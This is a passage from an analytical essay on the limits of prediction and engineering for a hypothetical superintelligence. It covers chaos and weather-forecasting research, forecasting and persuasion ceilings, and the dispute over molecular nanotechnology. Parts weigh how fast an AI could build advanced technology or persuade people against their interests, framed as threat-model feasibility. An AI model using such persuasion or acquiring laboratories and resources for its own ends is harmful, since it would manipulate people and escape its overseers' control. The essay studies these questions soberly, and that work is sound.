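Some predictions also remain possible without any control over the system. Heninger and Johnson note that we can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which. They add that some chaotic systems drift unpredictably from one pattern of behaviour to another, in which case we cannot predict even the averages.

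### Where the two-week limit came from

The pinball table is imaginary, so nobody has tested its limit. Weather is a better test. For more than half a century, most meteorologists have accepted that nobody can forecast a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead.

People usually credit the roughly two-week limit on weather forecasting to Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist behind the phrase "butterfly effect", but *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Charney's group found that errors in an early, primitive computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and the limit was extrapolated from that rate. An error an eighth as large as the usual difference between two days' weather would double three times in fifteen days. By then it would be as large as that difference,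 and the forecast would be useless.

Lorenz's contribution, in 1969, was a reason to think that better instruments could never push the limit back very far. In pinball, every thousandfold improvement in measurement buys the same four bounces, so there is no fixed limit until physics stops us from measuring any better. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, from continental weather systems down to gusts, and forecasts of the smaller ones fail faster. Suppose that measuring down to 10 kilometres instead of 100 bought an extra day, measuring down to 1 kilometre another half day, and each further step half as much as the one before. The gains would then add up to

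1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2 days,

however fine the measurements became. (The figures are invented, but the pattern is the one Lorenz described.) If the atmosphere behaves like this, the limit holds for every agent with any instruments.

The limit is less certain than its reputation suggests. Vonich and Hakim report that Lorenz's 1969 model leaves out important atmospheric processes, as later researchers pointed out and Lorenz eventually acknowledged. Simulations that include them suggest somewhat longer limits, of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

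### Skill at 33 days, in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim asked whether any starting conditions would let a model forecast the real weather well beyond two weeks. They used GraphCast, an AI model trained on weather records from 1979 to 2015 that forecasts in six-hour steps.

The researchers began with the standard estimate of the atmosphere's state at a given moment, ran the forecast, and compared it with the weather that followed. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how changing each number in the starting state would change the error. They adjusted the numbers slightly to reduce the error, ran the forecast again, and repeated this many times, first fitting two days of weather and then gradually longer periods.

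They did this for 732 start times, two on each day of 2020. Ten days into the forecast, the adjusted starting states reduced the error by 86 per cent on average and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 of the dates, they fitted 32 days of weather at higher numerical precision. Those forecasts kept some detectable skill until day 33 and met a common standard for useful skill until day 27.5.

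No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method works out the starting conditions from the weather it is supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim say that finding such conditions in real time remains an open problem. One of their checks shows how much the gains depend on hindsight. When they added the average of all 732 corrections to the ordinary starting states, the error fell by only 1 to 2 per cent.

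The corrections might repair errors in the estimated state of the atmosphere, or they might compensate for faults in GraphCast. To find out, Vonich and Hakim gave the corrected starting states to a second AI model, Pangu-Weather. Four days into the forecast, the error fell by 21 per cent on average, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of the corrections, because Pangu-Weather can't use all the information in them. Even so, a large part of GraphCast's improvement probably comes from tuning the inputs to that model.

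They have a reasonable argument for taking the rest seriously. If errors in small-scale motions wiped out all large-scale information within two weeks, no starting state that describes only the large scales should produce skilful forecasts of the real atmosphere for a month. The adjusted states also contain only about 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the weather they reproduce, so the fit doesn't come from storing that weather in the starting state.

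But GraphCast is itself chaotic, with small errors doubling in about a day. Over thirty days, a tiny change to the starting state can alter the forecast enormously, so someone who already knows the answer can use such changes to steer the model towards it. A starting state that leads to the right forecast doesn't prove that the atmosphere was really in that state. The experiment gives reason to doubt the traditional argument for a two-week limit, but it doesn't show that anyone could forecast further ahead.

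### What the AI models leave out

If meteorologists run a physics-based weather model twice from almost identical starting states, the two forecasts separate very quickly at first, and the smaller the initial difference, the faster it grows. In AI weather models, small differences grow at a slow and steady rate, whatever their size.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to coarse training data. The records average over wide areas and leave out much of what happens between time steps, so they omit most of the small, fast motions through which errors spread to larger scales. The models learn the average effect of these motions on large weather systems, but not how the motions amplify errors.

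The cleanest evidence comes from a set of equations in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained twelve networks of identical design on different portions of the data. The network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well, and errors in it grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. The network trained on the full data reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

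They then tested Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The growth of small errors was more like that in a physics-based model in the 1-hour version than in the 24-hour version, and the period of useful skill was 2.0 days instead of 9.3. This fits the explanation, but the 1-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, so its own mistakes have more chances to build up. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that the 1-hour version reproduces the real butterfly effect.

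Researchers have also trained AI weather models to run backwards in time, which conventional simulations can't do because friction and mixing make the reversed equations unstable. One of these models remained skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. This suggests that such models have learnt a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether four newer AI models, designed to produce a range of possible forecasts, reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. It reports that these models also struggle to do so. But the study covers only one start date, and three of the four models began with small-scale errors already at full size, so most of the direct evidence comes from the fourth.

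These findings mean that the 33-day result isn't direct evidence of how fast the atmosphere amplifies small errors, because the model that produced it doesn't amplify them as the atmosphere does. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that AI models do well without this growth because it matters less to large weather systems than meteorologists believed. To decide between the two interpretations, someone would have to show that better starting states, chosen without knowledge of the future, improve real forecasts beyond two weeks.

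Nobody has done that yet, so the intrinsic limit may be about two weeks, or it may be longer. Almost everyone in the dispute agrees that the atmosphere is chaotic, so no agent could forecast the weather for a particular afternoon next year. It is much less certain that no agent could ever forecast it twenty days ahead.

### A million trillion trillion years of records

An older argument about weather forecasting turned out to limit only one method. Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast weather well from past records alone. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that this would require about 10³⁰ years of records, but the universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

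The estimate concerned *analogue* forecasting, in which the forecaster finds a past day with almost the same weather as today and predicts that the same weather will follow. Close matches are rare because weather over a hemisphere can vary in many independent ways. If there were 30 of them, and a random past day had a one-in-ten chance of matching today in each, the forecaster would need about 10³⁰ days of records to expect one complete match. Each additional way would multiply that number by ten.

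Modern AI weather models learn from about forty years of records, and their forecasts rival the best physics-based ones. They learn a general rule for how the atmosphere changes over a few hours, rather than looking for a matching day, and can apply what happened in one region to similar conditions in another. Because their data are coarse, they also avoid the fastest growth of errors.

The original calculation may be sound for analogue forecasting, but it was wrong as a prediction about all forecasting from data. Someone who hears that a task needs an impossible amount of data should therefore ask which learning method the estimate assumes. No change of method would let an agent predict the hundredth bounce of the pinball, because the measurements don't contain the information it needs.

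### Three frames of a falling apple

Chaos limits what an agent can predict. Scarce evidence can also limit what it can infer about how the world works, even when nothing is chaotic. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *That Alien Message* makes the bold claim that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

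He says only that it would be considering general relativity as one hypothesis, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. titotal's 2023 reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, examines what the frames could distinguish and concludes that they couldn't reveal general relativity.

Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and each pixel covers one millimetre. An apple released at the first frame has fallen 5.4 millimetres by the second frame and 21.8 by the third. The agent can see that the apple is speeding up. But three positions are just enough to fix a starting height, a starting speed and one acceleration, so any theory in which the apple falls with constant acceleration fits them exactly, and no data remain to test it.

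Newton's theory also predicts that gravity gets stronger as the apple approaches the Earth's centre. Over this fall, the increase would move the apple by about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, a quarter of an atom's width and 40 million times smaller than a pixel. General relativity changes Newton's prediction at the Earth's surface by less than one part in a billion.

Better reasoning can't make up for this. If *A* and *B* are two theories, then after seeing the evidence the odds between them are

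(odds before) × P(evidence given *A*) / P(evidence given *B*).

When both theories predict the same pixels, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The agent may still prefer the simpler theory, but that preference doesn't come from the apple. "Constant downward acceleration" is simpler than either Newton's theory or Einstein's.

Yudkowsky could reply that he claimed only that the agent would think of the theory. An agent that systematically lists every simple set of equations might include general relativity, but it could do so before seeing the apple fall. Most feats depend on whether the agent has good enough reason to act on a hypothesis, and titotal's objection succeeds on that point.

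The essay still makes a good wider point, that people extract much less from their evidence than they could. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Nobody explained the discrepancy for 56 years, until Einstein did so with general relativity. A better physicist might have needed much less time with the same observations. We should therefore ask whether the existing data favour the right answer over its rivals before assuming that an agent could work it out by thought alone. If they don't, the agent has to collect more data, and whether it can depends on its starting position and deadline.

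### Ceilings in human affairs

Many disputed feats depend on predicting or influencing people, and nobody can do a calculation for that like the one for pinball. Some writers nevertheless infer from the complexity of society that AI could never be much better at this than humans are. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has real limits but points out that this is no reason to think humans are already close to them.

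His main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which volunteers put probabilities on political events. Forecasts were scored by squared error, on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50 per cent earns 0.5. At the end of the first year, the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25, and the others scored 0.37. Someone who always gave the correct answer a probability of 65 per cent would score about 0.25, and someone who always gave it 57 per cent would score about 0.37. A year later the superforecasters scored 0.07, equivalent to about 81 per cent, though the questions may have been easier.

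The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were at 100. Most of them had no special knowledge of the subjects, and some spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts. So the other participants were clearly well below any limit on accuracy, but we can't tell from this how far below it the superforecasters were. Sotala also notes that the accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance at three to five years, which could be because nobody can predict that far ahead or because nobody has yet learnt how.

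He adds that what counts as predictable depends on the forecaster's tools. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed theories they could use to decide what to measure. Politics might likewise become more predictable to an agent that could follow thousands of causes at once, although politicians, unlike the atmosphere, can read a forecast and change what they do in response.

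The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the limit is much closer to human performance. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. This prediction is specific enough to test, unlike most claims about such limits.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of forecasting ability. In October 2025 it reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best language models, but that the models were catching up and, on a simple extrapolation, would match them around the end of 2026. The models have improved a great deal since then, so the report is weak evidence of how they compare now.

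Even a tie with human forecasters wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predict only that AI won't pull clearly ahead. It wouldn't confirm their ceiling either, because a steadily improving system has to pass through the human level at some point. If the models then stalled at that level for several years while improving at other tasks, a nearby ceiling would be a good explanation. If they began to beat teams of superforecasters by a wide margin on new questions, the prediction would be wrong.

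Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. But a persuader doesn't have to plan everything in advance. A salesman watches the customer's face and changes his pitch, so he needs to predict only the next minute of the conversation. A limit on forecasting elections therefore gives us little reason to expect a limit on persuasion, unless people can leave the conversation or ask somebody else for advice.

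*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This is strong evidence against any general claim that trained people are already about as persuasive as any agent can be.

The donation study tests the narrower prediction only partly. Donors gave up money, so the AI did persuade people to act against their financial interests. But many people want to support a good cause and are glad afterwards that they did. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction matters most for acts that people have strong reasons to resist, such as giving a stranger their savings or the password to their employer's network. Researchers can't ethically cause that kind of harm in an experiment, but they could run harmless versions in which participants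 lose a small prize if they give in, and compare AI systems with experienced human fraudsters under the same conditions.

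## When no law forbids it: the dispute over molecular nanotechnology

Nobody can build a craft for the fifty-year voyage today, although no known law forbids it. The same is true of molecular nanotechnology, manufacturing by machines that join molecules at chosen positions. Engineers, chemists and physicists have argued about these machines for forty years and have produced detailed designs, detailed objections and, since 2025, some relevant experiments. The dispute is therefore a good test of what feasibility arguments can settle when the known laws of physics don't rule a technology out.

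### What the machines would do

Chemists usually mix huge numbers of molecules and let them collide at random. In *mechanosynthesis*, a device would instead carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and press it into place until a bond forms. The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the idea famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, where he called such devices assemblers. In his later designs, they work alongside conveyors and computers inside a desktop factory that could build large products, including more factories.

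The factories need to copy themselves because even a gram of material contains so many atoms. A gram of carbon has about 5 × 10²², so one device placing a million atoms a second would take 1.6 billion years to assemble it. Doing it in a day would take about 600 billion devices. A single device that could copy itself would produce that many after about 39 doublings, so the hard part is building the first one.

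Yudkowsky has long used molecular nanotechnology as an example of what a superintelligence could build quickly. In his sketch, the AI designs proteins that work as simple machines, uses those to make better machines, and ends with machines of diamond-like material. He calls this a lower bound, because he expects a superintelligence to find something at least as good. He relies on analyses like Drexler's for the claim that this much is physically attainable.

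### Designs that nobody can build yet

Drexler published his main analysis in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. He calls his method *exploratory engineering*. The engineer picks a design because its behaviour is easy to calculate, even if better designs probably exist, and leaves large safety margins so that it would still work if the calculations were moderately wrong. Drexler therefore preferred stiff, diamond-like parts in a vacuum to floppy proteins in water.

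Heat shows how this works. At room temperature everything vibrates, so a tiny mechanical arm might put its molecule in the wrong place. For an arm of stiffness *K*, the typical displacement is

σ = √(*kT*/*K*),

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. Suppose the arm has a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre. Then σ is about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. If a placement fails only when the arm is off by 0.1 nanometres, vibration will spoil about one in a million. Making the arm four times as stiff halves σ, and the chance of failure becomes negligible. The designer can then be wrong about the stiffness by a fair amount without changing the conclusion.

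This kind of reasoning has worked before. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation that relates a rocket's final speed to its fuel. It implies that a rocket burning hydrogen and oxygen must weigh about 8.5 times as much full as empty to reach orbit. That ratio is demanding but not absurd, and it was a good reason to think spaceflight was possible long before anyone could build the rocket. Drexler makes the same comparison in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, an exchange of letters in a chemistry magazine. But Tsiolkovsky's equation didn't show when spaceflight would happen, and Sputnik didn't fly until 1957.

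This kind of analysis can show that a machine would work if somebody had one. It is evidence about what is possible, but it leaves three large gaps.

The largest problem is how to build the first machine. The easiest way to build a stiff diamond arm might be to use another stiff diamond arm, which nobody has. Drexler proposes to start with molecules that assemble themselves in solution, use them to gain some control over position, and work up from there. He calls this a multistage engineering effort and doesn't claim to have worked out every stage.

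Surfaces cause more trouble. Engineers know how solid diamond behaves, but every placement happens at a surface, where atoms have unused bonds and can rearrange or react with whatever comes near.

The analysis can also miss kinds of error that nobody considered. A safety margin that allows for misjudged vibration does not protect against a side reaction the designer overlooked, and the one-in-a-million figure above covers only vibration.

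### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, attacked the idea in a 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. He asked how soon we would see Drexler's robots and answered "never".

Smalley's reasons appear in excerpts that Finney (2001) posted to a mailing list. How an atom bonds depends on all the atoms near it, so a robot that inserts one atom has to control the nearby atoms too. Smalley assumed that this takes a separate arm for each of them. The arms are also made of atoms, and they can't all fit in a space one nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also argued that the atom would stick to the arm carrying it, so the robot often couldn't release it in the right spot. He called this the "sticky fingers" problem and maintained that neither problem could be avoided.

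If Smalley was right, reliable mechanosynthesis is impossible for any agent. Drexler answered in 2003 that no one had proposed the fingers Smalley described. An enzyme brings reactive molecules together without gripping each atom, because the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to one another. This answers the "fat fingers" objection. To overcome the "sticky fingers" problem, a designer has to find a reaction in which the carried piece bonds more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool.

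Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but argued that it counted against Drexler, because enzymes work in water and nothing that works in water can build a silicon crystal, steel or most other materials of modern technology. If Drexler had some dry chemistry as precise as an enzyme's, Smalley said, it had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler replied that his factories contain no enzymes and that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without them. He proposed adding control of position to such reactions.

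The claim about water was Smalley's weakest. In a June 2004 letter, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler says he had heard of no scientist who would endorse it. Drexler co-founded the institute, so this is one party's account. But by then there was also independent evidence against Smalley. In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan had used a microscope tip to move selected silicon atoms by mechanical force alone, without water.

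Smalley's last letter contains a better argument. He wrote that if a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will react, but usually not in the way we want. He had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reactions that work reliably would be anything but "a very, very short list". This is a far weaker claim than "never", since it leaves open that some reactions may work, and the dispute becomes how many. It is also far harder to answer by reasoning alone. He weakened his argument by adding that Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy amounted to an admission that the idea couldn't work, which doesn't follow.

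### Moriarty, Phoenix and the National Research Council

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, moved individual atoms and molecules in his research. In 2004 he exchanged letters with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that took Drexler's factories seriously and wanted governments to prepare for them.

Moriarty asked which surface the builders would use for mechanosynthesis, what the tip of their tool would be made of, how they would know the tip's structure, and why a half-finished object wouldn't rearrange itself before the next piece arrived. He didn't argue that mechanosynthesis broke a law of physics. Phoenix replied that a factory needs only a few dependable reactions, since repeating them in different places can produce a great variety of shapes, much as a bricklayer can build many shapes from one kind of brick.

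That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a short list of reactions means a short list of products. But it doesn't supply those few reactions, and Moriarty was asking about them. He objected to claims about what could be reached starting from the laboratories of 2004.

In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council considered the question in *A Matter of Size*, its review of the national nanotechnology programme. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency that such manufacturing systems would eventually attain, or which lines of research would lead there. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

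Both camps could quote this, because the committee hadn't called the machines impossible but hadn't endorsed Drexler's performance figures either. The committee said it was unknown what could be achieved and at what speed, which was a fair summary of the evidence at the time.

### A dead field, or a quiet one

In 2023 a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations reviewed the progress made by then. The main effort had been the Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who built on Drexler's work. It hoped to have commercial factories by 2030. Its first goal was to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, and nearly all its publications were calculations.

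Some of the calculations revealed new problems. If two of the proposed tools met end to end, they would fuse. A tool that touched the side of another would pull off hydrogen atoms, which would also ruin it. Builders could keep the tools apart, but that gets harder when billions of them work side by side.

The only experimental team was Moriarty's, which had joined after his debate with Phoenix. It gave up on diamond after ten months because the surface was so hard to image. Only one group had imaged it atom by atom, and without such images a builder can't tell whether a placement has worked. This problem hadn't come up in any of the calculations about tools. The team switched to silicon, where it flipped pairs of atoms back and forth mechanically.

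The physicist concluded that the field was close to dead and guessed that Drexler's factories were at least sixty years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. This is a reason to doubt that anyone could get from current technology to such factories, and above all that they could do so quickly. Several readers objected that the pace of a few underfunded humans is weak evidence about a superintelligence. They had a point, but the pace is still relevant, because the slow steps in the laboratory included preparing samples, ordering parts and working out why experiments failed, and a cleverer experimenter would still have to do most of these things.

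The physicist's assessment of the state of the field was wrong. Readers mentioned two or three private companies still at work, one of them further along than the published literature suggested. The physicist had searched carefully, but companies often don't publish, so the search was likely to miss their work.

### Machines that would have to beat bacteria

Another critic, also writing in 2023, argued against the feasibility of a free-living microscopic robot that copies itself and outperforms living cells because it works on different principles. The essay raises more than a dozen difficulties, and the strongest combine into a dilemma about what fills the robot's interior.

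If the robot works in a liquid, the highly reactive molecules needed to build diamond will attack everything around them. If it works in a vacuum, it has to bring in raw materials without letting gas leak in, and pump out any that does. The critic argues that this would take too much energy at that scale, and that dry parts would also stick to one another. The robot might instead use flexible, enzyme-like molecules in water, but then it needs most of the machinery of a cell, and the rigid arms add nothing.

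This is an argument that a machine is impossible, but it applies only to the free-living robot. A desktop factory can sit inside an ordinary vacuum chamber with ordinary pumps and run on mains power. Even for the robot, "too much energy" means too much to compete with bacteria, which is a claim about performance. One reader complained that the essay changes one feature of a cell at a time and finds a problem with each change, whereas a designer could change several together so that they solve one another's problems. That may be so, but the reader didn't produce such a design.

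The critic also considered whether a superintelligence might find something they had missed. They replied that if someone slightly cleverer than the best human scientists could invent such robots, "even I would at least be able to see how". This reasoning resembles Humman's error in Yudkowsky's chess story, since no chemist has searched more than a tiny fraction of the possible designs.

### What living cells prove

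Both sides appeal to biology. Drexler pointed out that cells contain molecular machines that build more molecular machines, despite heat and quantum uncertainty. Smalley used the same cells to argue that precise chemistry needs water. Cells show that some of the properties claimed for molecular nanotechnology are possible, but not others, such as precise chemistry without water.

| Claimed property | Do cells show that it is possible? |
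|---|---|
| Molecular machines that work at room temperature | Yes |
| Products with a specified atomic structure | Yes, for proteins, DNA and similar molecules |
| Self-copying from simple materials | Yes; some bacteria double in about 20 minutes |
| Very low error rates | Yes for copying DNA, about one mistake per billion letters after repair |
| A million operations a second | Only for simple reactions; a ribosome adds about 20 amino acids a second |
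| Building in a vacuum | No |
| Rigid machinery of diamond or metal | No |

Every living thing contains self-copying molecular machines, so such machines are possible. But cells are evidence only for what cells can do, and the proposed molecular factories were supposed to do more, such as build a diamond gear in a vacuum a million times faster than a ribosome builds a protein.

The lack of a biological example isn't evidence of impossibility either. Evolution works by small changes to organisms that already survive, so most designs never arise. No animal has a jet engine, and no organism grows the pure silicon crystals that chipmakers grow by the tonne. Smalley listed materials that biology can't make, but people make all of them every day by other means.

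### Carbon on silicon, 2025 and 2026

The 2023 search overlooked CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. It began as the Nanofactory Corporation, which a Canadian banknote printer bought in 2017, according to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a page on Somewhereville, the website of one of the company's scientists. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote the company's main papers. Its researchers described their first surface-bound molecular tools in August 2025, as Somewhereville announced in *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025). They reported mechanical reactions that December.

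Their method answers one of Moriarty's questions. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal needle over a surface and maps the atoms by measuring a tiny electric current. The needle can also move atoms, but the experimenter seldom knows how the atoms at its end are arranged. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed this setup in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. They scattered tall molecules on a silicon surface and moved a chip with a flat silicon tip above them. Each molecule works as an upward-pointing needle of known structure that maps the chip.

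The same molecules are the tools. Each has three legs that attach to the surface, a rigid cage, and a pair of carbon atoms on top, capped by a protective iodine atom. The operator removes the iodine with a voltage, lines the molecule up with a chosen spot on the chip, and switches the voltage off. The operator then moves the two surfaces together in steps as small as 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair, and takes a new image after each attempt until something changes.

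In the first experiments, the exposed carbon pulled single hydrogen atoms off the chip. The calculated energy barrier was about 1.2 electronvolts when the surfaces were further apart, but it vanished as they came closer. The reaction therefore needs no heat, and it worked in 27 of 28 trials at 4 kelvin.

Adding atoms is harder, because the tool has to release them. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) began with silicon covered in hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms to make a reactive site. The tool left its carbon pair there in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The team arranged nine pairs in the shape of an X and added a second pair to an existing one, which made a chain of four carbon atoms. Their most elaborate sequence placed two such chains side by side in four steps, which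 succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, all four would succeed in about 70 per cent of attempts.

The same tool was much less reliable on bare silicon. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found that it deposited its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts and often removed a silicon atom instead. They then designed a tool to remove silicon, replacing the germanium atom under the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which holds the pair more tightly. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. The paper attributes the improvement to this one-atom change, but the new tool also had shorter legs, which may explain part of it.

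These experiments refute Smalley's claim that sticky fingers are unavoidable. A tool carried carbon to a chosen place and released it more than nine times in ten, in a vacuum and without extra arms. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a newsletter article for people interested in cryonics, concludes that his two problems are matters of design rather than fundamental prohibitions. The article isn't neutral, since its readers hope that molecular machines will revive frozen patients, but its conclusion is right for these reactions.

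Smalley's shorter claim still stands. The list of reactions that now work reliably is very short, and includes removing hydrogen, removing silicon, placing a carbon pair and extending it. Moriarty's worry about half-finished structures was also sound. When Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms around the gaps rearranged themselves, in one case apparently while the microscope was scanning them.

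The error rates are also far from what a factory needs. To have an even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake, a builder can fail only about once in 1.4 million steps. Even 163 successes in 163 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2 per cent. Builders can tolerate more failures if they correct them, and Blue and colleagues did once find and remove a stray silicon atom, but each correction takes time. At an optimistic minute per step, a million steps would take one microscope almost two years, and a million carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ grams.

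Outsiders can't yet check much of this. All the authors work or have worked for the company, which is trying to commercialise the technique and treats the underlying data as proprietary. They identified the products mainly from microscope images and simulations. *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026) reports that the carbon pairs look the same when made by a different method, which uses electrons to strip hydrogen from simple gases. This is a useful check, but that work also comes from CBN, so a replication by an unconnected laboratory would add a great deal.

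### Why calculation doesn't replace the laboratory

A superintelligence might avoid these years of trial and error if it could calculate what each tool would do before building it. The laws that govern chemistry are known well enough for this in principle, but solving the equations exactly would take far too much computation. The exact quantum description of *n* electrons is a function of 3*n* coordinates. A water molecule has ten electrons, so even if we allowed only ten values for each coordinate, we would have to store 10³⁰ numbers. Each tool in the CBN experiments has well over a hundred electrons.

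Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, replaces that enormous function with the density of electrons at each point in space, which depends on only three coordinates. In practice, it has to use an approximate formula for how the electrons affect one another. A more accurate standard method takes time that grows with the seventh power of the molecule's size, so doubling the size makes the calculation take 128 times as long. Shortcuts help, as with other hard computing problems, but they have to be accurate for the particular molecules involved.

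Small errors matter because the outcome often depends on a close race between two bonds. When two competing reactions at temperature *T* have energy barriers that differ by Δ*E*, the ratio of their rates is roughly

e^(Δ*E*/*kT*).

At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts in Δ*E* changes this ratio by a factor of about 50. A tool predicted to fail once in 1,000 attempts might instead fail once in 20. Errors of that size are common in density functional calculations.

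The CBN tool is such a case. As it pulls away from the chip, the carbon pair stays on the chip if its bond to germanium breaks, and comes away with the tool if its bond to silicon breaks. Cowie and colleagues calculated strengths of 5.200 electronvolts for the germanium bond and 5.139 for the silicon bond. On those numbers alone, the silicon bond should break slightly more easily and the tool should usually fail. In the experiments, the germanium bond broke almost every time. A fuller simulation of the whole movement reproduced this result, but anyone who had only the bond strengths would have had to run the experiment to find out.

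Freitas and Merkle's diamond tool had similar trouble in simulations. In one set, the germanium version failed to deposit its carbon four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium version succeeded every time. No experiment has settled which result is correct.

An agent can rely less on precise calculation by choosing reactions where one outcome is favoured by a wide margin, as Drexler recommends. In the redesigned silicon-removing tool, for example, the calculated strength of the bond holding the carbon pair was almost 0.3 electronvolts higher than before. The researchers expected this to favour removal, and it did. A superintelligence could probably find many such designs and test far more of them on a computer than people can. Simulations that take weeks wouldn't be a problem if its deadline were long.

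A more capable agent would still have to discover which of its approximations fail and what its simulation leaves out. Moriarty's team had to give up on diamond because nobody could see the surface well enough, a problem that no calculation of bond energies would have revealed. Knowing the underlying laws doesn't remove the need for experiments. Such an agent should need fewer of them and learn more from each, but nobody has a good way to estimate how many it would still need.

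### What is left of the quick version

Yudkowsky's example combines two claims. The first is that machines far better than today's could build things by placing molecules. Drexler's analysis, the cell and the CBN experiments all give this some support, although none of them shows that the desktop factory would work. The second is that a superintelligence could get from present laboratories to such machines quickly. *Nanosystems* offers almost no support for this, since it begins with the machines already built. The technology is therefore a reasonable lower bound on what an agent might eventually achieve, but not on what it could achieve by a given date.

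The time humans took is only a loose guide to how long a more capable agent would need. The Nanofactory Corporation was at work in 2008, and its successor first reported removing a hydrogen atom mechanically in 2025. In between, people had to design and synthesise new molecules, learn to make silicon tips that stay clean and flat, and build microscopes to hold them. An agent with a thousand laboratories might have done much of this in parallel, but one with only a rented data centre would first have had to get a laboratory or persuade somebody to lend it one.

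Drexler was right that chemists can direct a reaction by position without Smalley's fingers. Moriarty was right that in 2004 nobody knew how to begin, and the 2023 review was right that the field still has an enormous distance to go. These judgements are compatible because Drexler's concerns what is possible, while the other two concern what people could achieve. The quarrel lasted so long partly because Smalley said "never" and Drexler gave confident performance figures, which encouraged each side to treat doubts about the other's claim as support for its own.

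The diamond tool also shows how little a failed design may prove. Nobody ever got it to place carbon on diamond, and Moriarty's team had good reasons to stop trying. Two of the people behind the diamond tool then helped place carbon on silicon with a different tool and a different microscope. A critic who had refuted the diamond tool in every detail would still have been wrong to conclude that mechanosynthesis couldn't work.

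Yudkowsky chose this example because he thought it was the best-analysed case of something attainable, so its details matter. If it runs into trouble, we should become somewhat less confident in the general claim. Defenders of the example sometimes say its details don't matter at all, since a superintelligence would use some other route if this one failed. But a route through modified proteins or living cells, while it avoids the difficulties of diamond and vacuum, gives up the speed and rigidity that made Drexler's machines so impressive, and its designer would still have to find out in a laboratory what the molecules do.

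## Judging expert verdicts from outside the field

Suppose two experienced engineers disagree about the fifty-year voyage to Proxima Centauri. One says that interstellar dust would wear away any hull traveling at a twelfth of the speed of light. The other says that a thin shield flown ahead of the craft would turn the dust into harmless gas. Someone without training can understand both statements but can't check either. Readers of the letters between Smalley and Drexler on nanotechnology had the same difficulty.

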